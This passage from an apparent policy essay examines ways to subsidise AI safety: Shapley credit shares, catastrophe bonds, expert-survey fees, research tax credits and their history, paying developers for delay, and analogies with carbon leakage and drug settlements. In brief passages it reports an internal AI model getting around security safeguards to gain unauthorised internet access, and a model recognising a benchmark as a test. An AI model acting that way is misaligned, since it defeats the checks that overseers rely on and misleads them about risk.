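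The shares also depend on how the government measures an improvement. Suppose one safeguard halves a 1% risk and the other cuts it by 90%, so together they remove 0.95 percentage points. The weaker safeguard's ordinary Shapley share is 0.275 points. Murray and colleagues, who use Shapley shares to work out which factors raise the risk of cyberattacks, apply them to the logarithm of the risk because the factors multiply. That method gives the weaker safeguard 23% of the credit, or 0.22 points. Neither method is wrong, but the difference is worth nearly $1.9 trillion to the weaker safeguard's developer.

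The calculation also becomes unmanageable as safeguards accumulate, because it needs a risk estimate for every combination of them. Two safeguards require 4 estimates, ten require 1,024 and twenty require more than a million. A frontier model may well have twenty, counting its training, filters, monitors and security controls, and other companies' defences also affect the risk.

### Proposed risk scores

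Some researchers would replace these separate measures with a standard score. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put up money as collateral, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a specified AI disaster occurs, the investors lose some or all of the collateral, which goes to compensation. A Catastrophic Risk Index, based on independent audits of each developer's safety practices, would set part of the yearly return, so safer developers would pay less.

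Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want an extra 8% to 12% for taking such an uncertain risk. The coupon would then be 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of compensation. If a better score lowered one developer's coupon from 14% to 10% on $100 million of collateral, that developer would save $4 million a year, which is a small reward for a large AI company.

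Unlike a subsidy, the bonds need no baseline, and they make investors who underestimate the risk lose their own money. But the index would grade safety practices rather than estimate the chance of catastrophe, and some of its tests could have the same faults as other benchmarks. Like ordinary insurers, investors would have no reason to price the risk of extinction, although Reti and Weil expect better safety practices to reduce that risk too. Even $500 million is less than a six-hundredth of the price of one basis point.

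Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a government fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of how likely the run is to lead to disaster. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Experts say whether a disaster is likely and predict how the others will answer, and they earn a bonus if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40% say a disaster is likely but the average prediction was 25%, those 40% earn a bonus. People tend to expect others to share their opinions, so an honest answer is the one most likely to be more common than predicted. Officials can pay the bonuses without waiting to see whether a disaster occurs.

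Developers would take part in the survey, although they would gain by understating the risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, recruiting mostly independent experts and heavily fining anyone who colludes. The revenue could help fund safety research. If a government used the same survey to set a subsidy, it would need estimates of the risk with and without each safeguard, and developers would want to exaggerate the risk without it.

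The method rewards honest reports, even if they are inaccurate. If most experts rely on the same benchmark, and the model they are judging recognised it as a test, they could all honestly report a reduction in risk that never happened.

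## Paying for safety research: tax credit proposals and the record of research credits

The closest existing proposals to a Pigouvian subsidy for AI safety are tax credits, which lower a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on certain research. Nobody can verify that extinction risk has fallen by a basis point. With a tax credit, the government doesn't have to estimate risk, because the subsidy depends on the developer's safety spending, such as salaries and computing bills, which an accountant can check.

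A tax credit rewards spending on research whether or not it improves safety. Suppose two developers each spend $40 million on research, and one removes a basis point of risk while the other removes nothing. With a 25% credit, each receives $10 million, although the first has produced a benefit worth $340 billion. On the other hand, a bad estimate of the risk can't cost the government trillions of dollars. And a developer won't start research it considers worthless, because it still has to pay three-quarters of the cost.

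### The two proposals

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a March 2025 memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before and publish the findings, except for anything too dangerous to release. It would also need a public scaling policy, which explains how it assesses and manages the risks of more powerful models. The Treasury would run the credit, which would expire after ten years.

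The group planned to ask Republicans to include the credit in a budget reconciliation bill, according to Axios. Faivre and Cen explain that this route is attractive because the Senate can pass such bills with a simple majority instead of the larger one that most legislation needs.

The credit would cover eight areas of research. Some, such as alignment and protection against attacks, bear directly on catastrophic risk, but others, such as data privacy and fairness, mostly don't. "Human-AI collaboration" could include much of the work of designing a chatbot. The scaling policy might have little effect. Haykel notes in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a longer explanation of the proposal, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have similar documents.

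In *Racing to Safety* (2026), the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies spend dozens or even hundreds of times as much on capabilities as on safety. They propose a broader scheme that includes a tax credit for safety research, a credit for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects.

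The customers' credit resembles U.S. tax breaks for efficient appliances. In an example from *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026), a business gets back 10% of its AI bill if it chooses a certified system. Foreign developers would also have a reason to seek certification, just as Korean appliance makers redesigned their products to qualify for the American tax breaks. But if customers already spend $10 billion a year on systems that meet the standard, the government pays $1 billion a year before any system becomes safer. The discount also encourages people to use more AI, and it gives developers no direct reason to be careful with models they use only internally.

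According to Narotzki, who reviewed a 2025 draft of the article, a company would pay a tax surcharge for preventable risks and could lose its earlier credits if its systems caused a serious safety failure. The surcharge is essentially a Pigouvian charge. Taking back credits is a much weaker deterrent, because a company can lose no more than it received.

Congress doesn't appear to have taken up either proposal. The AI tax credits in recent bills are mostly for training workers. A broad AI bill drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) has a credit for teaching employees about cybersecurity, and American Action Forum, a think tank, lists a proposed credit of 50% for that purpose. FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach* describes another bill, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, that would subsidise AI training for workers.

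### Using last year's spending as the baseline

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the credit to pay for new research, so its proposal requires developers to spend more on safety research than they did the previous year. Its memo isn't entirely clear about whether the credit then covers all of a developer's safety research or only the increase, and both versions have serious problems.

If a 25% credit covers only the increase over the previous year's spending, a developer that spends an extra dollar this year earns 25 cents. But that dollar also raises next year's baseline, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth 22.7 cents today, so the developer gains only 2.3 cents.

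Haykel's explanation supports the other reading. In Haykel's example, a company called Matrix spends $40 million on qualifying research and receives a credit of 25% of the full amount, without subtracting the previous year's spending. If Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, it would therefore receive $10 million for adding $1 million of research, but if it had spent $41 million, it would receive nothing.

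Under this version, a developer with a flat budget could add one dollar a year and have the government pay a quarter of the total. A developer with a shrinking budget could bunch its spending into alternate years:

| Year | Planned spending | Bunched spending | Credit if bunched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50m | $30m | $0 |
| 2 | $46m | $66m | $16.5m |
| 3 | $42m | $20m | $0 |
| 4 | $38m | $60m | $15m |
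| Total | $176m | $176m | $31.5m |

The bunched budget earns $31.5 million for the same amount of research as the planned budget, which falls every year and earns nothing. Pay for researchers is a large part of most research budgets, and a company wouldn't want to hire and fire people every year to bunch its spending. But safety research also uses a lot of computing power, and spending on that is easier to move from one year to another.

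The credit's value is also unclear. Haykel calls the $10 million a "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. A true credit would cut the company's tax bill by $10 million, but exempting $10 million of income at the 21% federal corporate rate would save it $2.1 million, or about 5% of what it spent. A developer that makes a loss owes no income tax, so neither version would help it unless the government paid the credit in cash or let the company sell it, both of which Haykel mentions.

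### The American research credit

The United States tried a moving baseline in the 1980s. Its general research credit paid 25%, and later 20%, of a company's research spending above its average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of spending therefore raised the baseline by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years.

Fast-growing companies faced another problem. The law set the baseline at no less than half of current spending, so a company that had more than doubled its research earned only 12.5 cents on an extra dollar. If its growth then slowed, the dollar cost it more in later credits than it had earned. With a 25% credit and a 10% discount rate, the sums are:

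| Baseline | Net value of the credit on an extra dollar |
|---|---|
| Last year's spending | 2.3 cents |
| Average of the last three years | 4.3 cents |
| The same, for a company that has just more than doubled its research | −8.2 cents |
| A fixed period in the past | 25 cents |

These figures roughly match what happened. In *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s*, Hall (1993) calculated, using about 1,000 American manufacturers a year, that the research credit was worth about 4 cents per extra dollar of research. In every year from 1981 to 1989, between 18% and 31% of the firms would have lost credit overall by doing more research. The same could happen to AI developers whose safety teams are growing quickly.

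In 1989 Congress replaced the moving baseline with a fixed one, based on the share of sales revenue each firm spent on research between 1984 and 1988. Hall finds that no firm then had a negative incentive, and that the average incentive rose to between 7% and 8%. But about 40% of firms were spending less than their new baselines, so they received no credit for an extra dollar of research.

Tax officials also struggled to check research budgets from years before. *The Effectiveness of Research and Experimentation Tax Credits* (1995), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that officials usually had to accept the company's own figure. A fixed baseline would become outdated even faster in AI. If the baseline were safety spending in 2023, a developer that has since grown tenfold could count most of its current safety budget as an increase, whether or not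 the credit had affected it.

Economists disagree about how much research the American credit produced. Robert Eisner and colleagues found no reliable evidence of any effect in its first years. *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending* cites an estimate by Rosanne Altshuler, based on confidential tax records, that the average incentive between 1981 and 1984 was less than a tenth of the official 25%. Hall, who had data for the whole decade, found that companies responded strongly even to a small incentive, and that the extra research was worth more than the tax revenue the government lost. Tassey (2007), in *Tax incentives for innovation*, concluded that the credit had never been effective, mainly because it was small and covered only increases in research spending.

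Hall's result is encouraging for a well-designed credit, but it measures reported spending. According to OTA, the best studies found about one extra dollar of reported research for each dollar of lost tax revenue. Companies had responded only a third to half as strongly to other changes in the cost of research. One possible explanation is that some of the increase was existing research that companies had started to report under a different heading.

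OTA's interviews with executives also suggest that the credit affected the size of research budgets but had little influence on which projects companies chose. A safety credit is meant to change that choice. The interviews aren't strong evidence that it would fail, though, because the general credit paid the same rate for all qualifying research and so gave executives little reason to prefer one project to another.

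Congress repeatedly let the credit expire or renewed it for only a year or two, which made it hard for companies to plan around. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a ten-year credit, which would be long enough for a company to hire a team and keep it.

### Relabelled research

The clearest evidence that companies relabel other spending as research to get a tax break comes from China. Its InnoCom programme cuts a qualifying firm's corporate tax rate to 15%, compared with a standard rate of 25% since 2008. Among other conditions, large firms must spend at least 3% of their revenue on research. Suppose a large firm has revenue of 1 billion yuan, a taxable profit of 100 million and a research budget of 29 million. By reporting another 1 million of research, it can save about 10 million in tax.

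*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that many firms reported just enough research to qualify for the tax cuts. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, along with general management costs. At the qualifying thresholds, the other administrative expenses dropped sharply, which suggests that firms had relabelled ordinary costs as research. Using a model fitted to these patterns, Chen, Liu and colleagues estimate that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled and the rest was real. They also find that the real research made firms more productive.

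A share that large could easily hide the effect of an AI credit. Suppose a developer spends $40 million on safety research one year and reports $50 million the next. If 24.2% of the $50 million is relabelled, the developer's actual spending fell to about $38 million. Haykel's version of the credit would also create a threshold like China's, because a developer just short of last year's total could gain millions by relabelling a few more expenses as safety research.

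Relabelling is more common in some industries than in others. OTA found little of it in the pharmaceutical industry, and suggested that it depends on the kind of research an industry does and how well the tax definition fits that research. In AI, the same engineers often work on safety and on making models more capable, and may use the same computers and data for both.

Arbel considers this the most serious objection to subsidising safety research. One reply is that independent attestation and audits can limit abuse. Another is that AI companies already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so it would be "economically irrational" for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially since getting caught would hurt their reputations.

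The second reply doesn't address relabelling, in which a company diverts nothing but claims the credit for work it was going to do anyway. Suppose a company relabels $100 million of ordinary research and receives a credit of $25 million. If auditors catch it, it must return the money and pay a penalty of $5 million. Relabelling is then profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is above 83%. Bad publicity would also deter companies, but a doubtful label is easier to defend than an invented expense. The sums may also be large, since a developer that managed to classify $4 billion of research as safety would receive $1 billion.

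Audits are a better answer, and they should be easier in AI because there are only a few leading developers to inspect. Chen, Liu and colleagues find that China's programme made relabelling more costly because inspectors could concentrate on the firms that applied. Inspectors of AI developers could interview researchers and examine computing logs as well as the accounts.

A tax credit for safety research would need a definition of safety research. In 1981 Congress asked the Treasury to clarify what counted as research for an existing tax deduction, and the Treasury issued the final rules in 1994. By 1995 it still hadn't finished the rules for the research credit's own definition, which Congress had revised in 1986. AI methods can change completely in much less time. Narotzki reports that the 2025 draft acknowledges that there are no accepted safety measures and that tax agencies lack technical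 expertise. The draft proposes starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refining them later. That would get the credit started, but broad categories also make it easiest for companies to relabel other spending as safety research.

### Orphan drugs and research without customers

Arbel models the safety credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. The law encouraged American drug companies to work on rare diseases, which affect too few patients for drugs to be profitable. It gave them research grants, a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials, and seven years in which no competitor could sell the same drug for the same disease. *The US Orphan Drug Act* (2010) counts 352 approved drugs by about 2010.

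Arbel argues that the act worked by changing how rich companies spent each additional dollar, and that AI developers have the same problem. OpenAI, for instance, promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but according to Arbel gave the team only 1% to 2%.

The number of approved drugs doesn't measure the credit's effect, since companies would have developed some of them anyway and exclusive sales rights may have mattered more. Yin's *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008) found a large and lasting increase in new clinical trials for the more common rare diseases, but a limited effect for the rarest. Yin's explanation is that a tax credit lowers the cost of research but adds nothing to the revenue from a successful drug, so it does less when there are few customers.

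The same reasoning applies to a 25% credit for AI safety. A project that costs $100 million costs the developer $75 million after the credit. If the developer expects to earn $120 million, it would have gone ahead anyway and the credit is wasted. If it expects $80 million, the credit makes the project profitable. If it expects $10 million, the project still loses money. So a 25% credit changes a profit-seeking company's decisions only for projects it expects to earn back between 75% and 100% of their cost.

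Much of the research on extinction risk probably earns less than that, because few customers will pay extra for protection that everybody shares. Companies do some of it for other reasons, as when Anthropic moved staff to safety work without being paid to. But to make a project with almost no commercial value profitable, the government would have to cover almost all of its cost, and it might as well offer a grant. OTA reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary research, considering a tax credit reasonable for increasing research in general but relatively ineffective for supporting particular kinds that the market neglects.

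Drug companies also fit the categories by dividing familiar diseases into "new" rare ones. Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization*, found that some of the new drugs were for diseases defined this way. Regulators still had to find each drug safe and effective before it went on sale, but a safety paper that qualifies for an AI credit wouldn't have to pass any comparable test.

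### Research that makes AI both safer and more capable

Even an honest developer may not be able to say whether a project is for safety or capability. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The aim was to make AI do what people intend, but the method also made chatbots much more useful to customers. Measuring the results doesn't separate safety from capability either, since *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate with general capability.

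Suppose a project makes a developer's current models more reliable, which removes 2 units of risk, but also lets the developer release a more powerful system, which adds 3. An audit would confirm that every dollar went to real safety research, but the credit has helped to raise total risk by 1 unit. In Gan's race model, companies responded to more productive safety research by putting more computing power into capabilities, which undid about a quarter of the benefit.

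A 25% credit is especially likely to fund safety research that also improves a product, because such work is more likely to earn back most of its cost. Excluding all research that the developer uses in its products would rule out some of the most valuable safety work, such as preventing a model from helping to make weapons, which is only useful once it is in the product. The government might do better to pay a lower rate for research with obvious commercial uses and a higher one for work that only tests or restrains a model. Companies would then argue about which rate applied, but a mistake would cost the government less than under an all-or-nothing rule.

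If a credit pays for research that a company would have done anyway, the company can spend the money it saves on anything, including larger models. The credit's conditions may direct that money to developers that are slightly more careful than their rivals, such as those with public scaling policies. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, subsidising a somewhat more safety-conscious developer can often be harmful. A credit that lowers the price of safety work should do better than their subsidy, which the recipient could spend on anything, but relabelling would remove much of that difference.

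### Methods that rivals can copy

A safety method may do more good at other companies than at the one that invented it. Arbel gives the example of the three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959 and let other carmakers use. Volvo estimates that seat belts have saved more than a million lives. A tax on each carmaker's own accidents would have given Volvo no reason to share the design.

Americans for Responsible Innovation tries to secure this benefit by requiring developers to publish. But suppose a method costs $40 million to develop and gives its inventor a commercial advantage worth $30 million as long as rivals don't have it. The credit is worth $10 million, so the company would rather give it up and keep the method secret. It would claim the credit for findings that it planned to publish anyway or that rivals wouldn't want. It might also use the exception for dangerous information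 to leave the important details out of a paper, and tax officials would find it hard to judge whether the omissions were justified.

Paying for adoption would give a better incentive. Arbel suggests patents with compulsory licences, which would let rivals use a safety method for a modest royalty. The inventor's income would depend on how many companies used the method, which is a better measure of its benefit than the cost of the research. However, royalties would discourage some rivals from adopting the method, and an inventor can't easily tell how a competitor trains its models. The government could avoid discouraging rivals by paying the royalties itself. Inspectors would need to confirm that each company used the method, and officials would still have to estimate how many would have found it independently.

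Arbel also proposes rewarding companies with prestige, such as a presidential medal given each year to a few developers that agree to publish certain safety practices. One precedent is an American workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. This doesn't show that the programme prevents injuries, because unusually safe workplaces are the most likely to join. But a medal would cost very little, so it could be worthwhile even if its effect were small.

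Wider publication might make things worse. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom)*, a forum post about the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that cautious companies will adopt new safety methods and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and pull ahead. The leading company would then be more reckless than if nobody had done the research. This is plausible for methods that take a lot of time or computing power, but less likely for a cheap monitoring tool that doesn't slow anyone down.

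Seat belts had the same problem of uneven adoption. Ford offered them for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over its competitors. Federal law didn't require belts in new American cars until nine years after Volvo made its own belt design standard equipment. A government that subsidised an expensive AI safety method might likewise have to require every developer to use it. Arbel expects subsidies to help, because research can show what a sensible rule would require, and courts could treat widely used methods as the standard of reasonable care.

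## Paying for delay and for slowing rivals

To pay a developer for delaying a dangerous system, officials have to decide when the developer would otherwise have gone ahead. A developer that claims a tax credit for safety research can at least show what it spent on salaries, but a delay has no comparable expense to document.

A government could pay for delay in three ways. It could pay a developer to slow down, pay the developer's rivals to slow down (or let the developer pay them), or reward the developer for slowing its rivals by any means. The third is the most dangerous because the developer can earn the reward only by changing what happens at another company.

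### Rewards for making a rival slower

Suppose a month's delay at a rival is worth 10 to the public, and the government pays 10 to whoever causes it. A developer could spend 4 negotiating an agreement with the rival and come out 6 ahead, or spend 1 hiring away the engineers who run the rival's training and come out 9 ahead. Sabotage might be cheaper still. A scheme that pays only for the delay would pay the same for all three. Some methods would also make the rival more dangerous. If the developer hired away the rival's safety team, for example, the rival might lose a few months and then release a worse-tested system.

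Developers already gain customers when a rival falls behind, so they have some reason to slow rivals even without a subsidy. Slowing a rival lowers total risk only if the companies that take its place are more careful.

Lobbying is harder to judge than sabotage because the same law can protect the public and hurt a competitor. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit, among the criticisms that followed. The signatories could reply that a slowdown would cost their employers money, but that reply would be much weaker if those employers earned a subsidy for every month a new law delayed their rivals.

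Even a rule that applies to everyone can favour one company. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to require developers to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers. This would barely affect a company that already does so but would heavily burden a newcomer with few customers. AI Futures Project argues that such rules are still harder to use against a particular company than rules that depend on an assessor's judgement. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, fears that developers required to argue that their models are safe would continue as before, but with official approval.

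Developers can also influence rivals in ways a government would want to encourage. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters. Mowshowitz also argues that competing at the frontier leads rivals to race as well as to copy Anthropic's standards. Paying rivals for adopting a practice would be simpler than estimating Anthropic's net influence on them.

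### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the best-documented case of a developer slowing itself down, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Anthropic would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

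Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated how much the measures would postpone dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the pretraining delay would postpone it by a median of 2 to 3 days, because the rest of the company's research continues. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. The table combines the two sets of estimates and assumes that developers keep up the waiting periods as AI takes over more of the research.

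| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Suppose the government paid $100 million for each day of delay. Anthropic could claim $4.2 billion for the 42 days it announced, but the modelled delay is two to three days, worth $200 million to $300 million. By that estimate, the payment would be 14 to 21 times too large. Lifland thinks the model's figure is slightly too low, but even if the true delay were twice that figure, the payment would still be 7 to 10.5 times too large.

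The same price could be too low for the waiting period. A 14-day wait can postpone a milestone by more than 14 days because it applies to each new model, so each model starts helping to develop its successor a little later. Officials therefore couldn't correct the price by applying one discount to every announced day.

These estimates leave out much of what Anthropic was trying to achieve. It delayed pretraining mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. If the extra time prevents a theft, that could matter far more than two or three days. A subsidy that counted days would also leave out that benefit.

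A more basic problem is that Anthropic delayed without a subsidy, so the whole $4.2 billion would have been wasted unless it persuaded the company to wait longer.

Anthropic may even have profited. Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which would be $70 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. One morning's trading is weak evidence of why the shares rose, especially as rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. But if investors do reward a company for caution, it has less need of a subsidy.

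Outsiders can't easily check what the company had planned, either. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time on their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on that. Whistleblowing seems plausible if a company makes a false public statement, but a subsidy would also encourage quieter exaggeration. A company that always meant to start in January could list a November start in its plans and then collect the subsidy for six weeks of delay.

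A subsidy for delay could also reward a company whose safeguards fail. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A subsidy for each day of delay would have paid OpenAI for this pause, while a careful company that had no such failure, and so no reason to stop, would have received nothing.

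### Measuring a delay

A waiting period is easier to verify than a postponed start. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that developers send an auditor a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each new model version, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The date of the hash shows when the wait began, so the auditor doesn't need to know the company's original plans.

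Developers could still argue about which models the rule covers. The proposal applies it to any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and developers who wrongly claim an exemption pay a penalty. The proposal also lets training continue during the wait. Stopping training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing and let better methods accumulate unused. A company that applied those methods when the wait ended could make up much of the delay the government had paid for.

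OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting the models themselves, partly by their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A government could pay developers that stayed above the limit, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a developer can manipulate the measure. For instance, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. Pachocki acknowledges other problems, including that the limit would not cover advances made after pretraining.

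The value of a day's delay also depends on when it happens. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in AI development, when progress is fastest and the available AI systems can help most with safety research. A flat daily payment would instead encourage companies to delay early, when waiting costs them less.

A government might do better to pay for how a company uses its computing power during a delay. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, to safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would give its discoveries to competitors. Officials would therefore have less need to decide which research counts as safety, a decision that makes a tax credit easy to abuse. They would still need to know how much safety work the company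 would have done without the money.

### Rivals that carry on

A delay at one developer does less good if its customers and researchers move to another. The equivalent effect in climate policy is called leakage, and its standard measure is the increase in emissions outside the countries taking action divided by the reduction inside them. If a pause removes 4 units of risk at one AI company and adds 1 unit at its rivals, leakage is 25%, and the government should pay for 3 units instead of 4.

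Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, reports that most estimates of carbon leakage are between 5% and 25%. Leakage can be higher when few countries take part or when studies look further ahead. One long-term study that let firms enter and leave the market found that leakage could reach 130%, meaning the policy increased total emissions. A single AI developer that pauses is about the smallest coalition possible, so leakage from its pause could also be high.

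Leakage between AI developers can also be negative. Some companies improve their models through distillation, which means training them on a stronger model's answers. If the company with the stronger model slows down, its imitators have less to copy. In the example, if the rivals' risk fell by 1 unit instead of rising, the pause would remove 5 units in total.

This matters most for Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because China relies heavily on distillation and on algorithms discovered in the United States. The group also notes that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they race ahead, China may steal the resulting models soon afterwards. A pause used to improve security could even lengthen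 the American lead.

These are one group's estimates, and they apply to a halt by all American companies. If only Anthropic paused, Chinese developers could distil from OpenAI's or Google's models instead.

### Whether a pause is desirable

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want AI development to slow down, but they disagree about pausing it. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", believing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

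Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China.

Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

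The effect of paying a careful company to stop also depends on who would lead in its place. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines about an 80% chance that things go right if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. On those numbers, a government that paid Anthropic to stop would raise the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points. The percentages are only illustrative, and the argument is much weaker if every leading company has to stop at once.

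The two sides would therefore judge a subsidy very differently. In Amodei's view, paying for a few weeks of extra care could be sensible, but paying American developers enough to halt them could do great harm. In Lifland's view, a few weeks would help but fall far short of what is needed, and the AI Futures Project estimates that domestic measures can gain a year or so at most. Both sides support waiting periods that bind all the leading American developers. Amodei proposes starting with 60 to 90 days, and Lifland would go longer. Such a rule would reduce leakage between American companies without requiring the government to pay anyone.

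### Buying coal to leave it in the ground

Climate economists have studied how to pay outsiders who won't join an agreement. If a group of countries cuts its own oil consumption, the world price falls and other countries burn more. If it cuts its own production, the price rises and other countries pump more. Harstad proposes that the group buy oil, gas and coal deposits in those other countries and leave them in the ground.

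The group should buy the deposits that are barely worth exploiting. Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel and burning a barrel does $15 of harm. A deposit that costs $68 a barrel to extract would earn its owner only $2 a barrel, so the owner should be willing to sell it cheaply. The group buys every foreign deposit with extraction costs between $55 and $70. When it then cuts its own production and the price rises slightly, other countries have no deposits left that the higher price would make profitable. In Harstad's model, this stops the leakage completely.

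The equivalent in AI might be to pay a developer that can only just afford to train a dangerous model, since it would give up the least by cancelling. The government could also buy the chips such a developer would need. But another developer can build a similar model if the first cancels, and factories can replace the chips the government buys, whereas nobody else can extract the oil from a deposit once the group has bought it.

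Harstad describes a version of this problem for oil. If countries can sell deposits they would never have exploited, they have a reason to search for more. Harstad suggests paying countries not to search, but a government could hardly pay everyone who might start an AI company.

Paying outsiders can also make joining an agreement less attractive. In one version of Harstad's model, with identical countries, three join the climate group when nobody can trade deposits. If the group must compensate each outside country for everything it gives up, only two join, because staying out is profitable. If the compensation is lower, every country may join. An AI developer would likewise have little reason to join a voluntary slowdown if companies that refused would likely later be paid to slow down.

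### Ecuador's offer

In 2007 Ecuador tried to raise $3.6 billion from other countries in return for leaving more than 840 million barrels of oil under Yasuní, a national park in the Amazon. The sum was about half of what the oil was expected to earn. Americas Quarterly reports that the plan would have kept 400 million tons of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere, which works out at $9 a ton. Harstad said in Mongabay's *Want to stop climate change* (2012) that such projects were the best and perhaps the ideal way to reduce emissions.

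By August 2013 Ecuador had received $13 million in donations, less than 0.5% of what it wanted, and $116 million in pledges. President Rafael Correa ended the offer and opened the area to drilling. "We weren't asking for charity," he said, according to PBS (2013). He also argued that the oil was now worth $18 billion, $11 billion more than Ecuador had first expected.

Part of the trouble was that the unburned oil was a public good, so each country could leave the others to pay. Ecuador also left the oil in the ground for the six years it waited, so potential donors had little reason to hurry. A government has even less reason to pay an AI developer that has already announced a delay.

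Americas Quarterly puts much of the blame for the plan's failure on Correa, whose government was inflexible and unclear about how it would manage the money. Martin praised the plan in 2011 in *Ecuador's Yasuní-ITT Initiative*, but later blamed its failure partly on Correa's public "Plan B" of negotiating with oil companies. Like Ecuador, anyone who sells a promise not to act has to convince the buyer that they would go ahead without the money, because the payment is additional only if it changes what they do. But the more eagerly they prepare to go ahead, the less the buyer will trust them to keep the promise, and the more the offer resembles extortion.

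Like the oil, a delayed AI model may rise in value, so a payment that was enough to postpone it in January may be too small by June. Harstad suggests leasing deposits where a country might later take them back, which means paying the owner not to exploit them yet. Monthly payments would suit an AI delay for the same reason, since the government could stop paying as soon as the company resumed work.

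### Paying a competitor to wait

Drug companies have arranged payments for delay more successfully than Ecuador, because both sides profit. Solvay obtained a patent on its testosterone drug, AndroGel, in 2003. Actavis and another company soon applied to sell cheaper generic versions, and Solvay sued them. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides FTC v. Actavis, Inc* describes the settlement with Actavis. Solvay paid Actavis, which agreed to help market AndroGel and to keep its own generic off the market until 2015, about five years before the patent expired.

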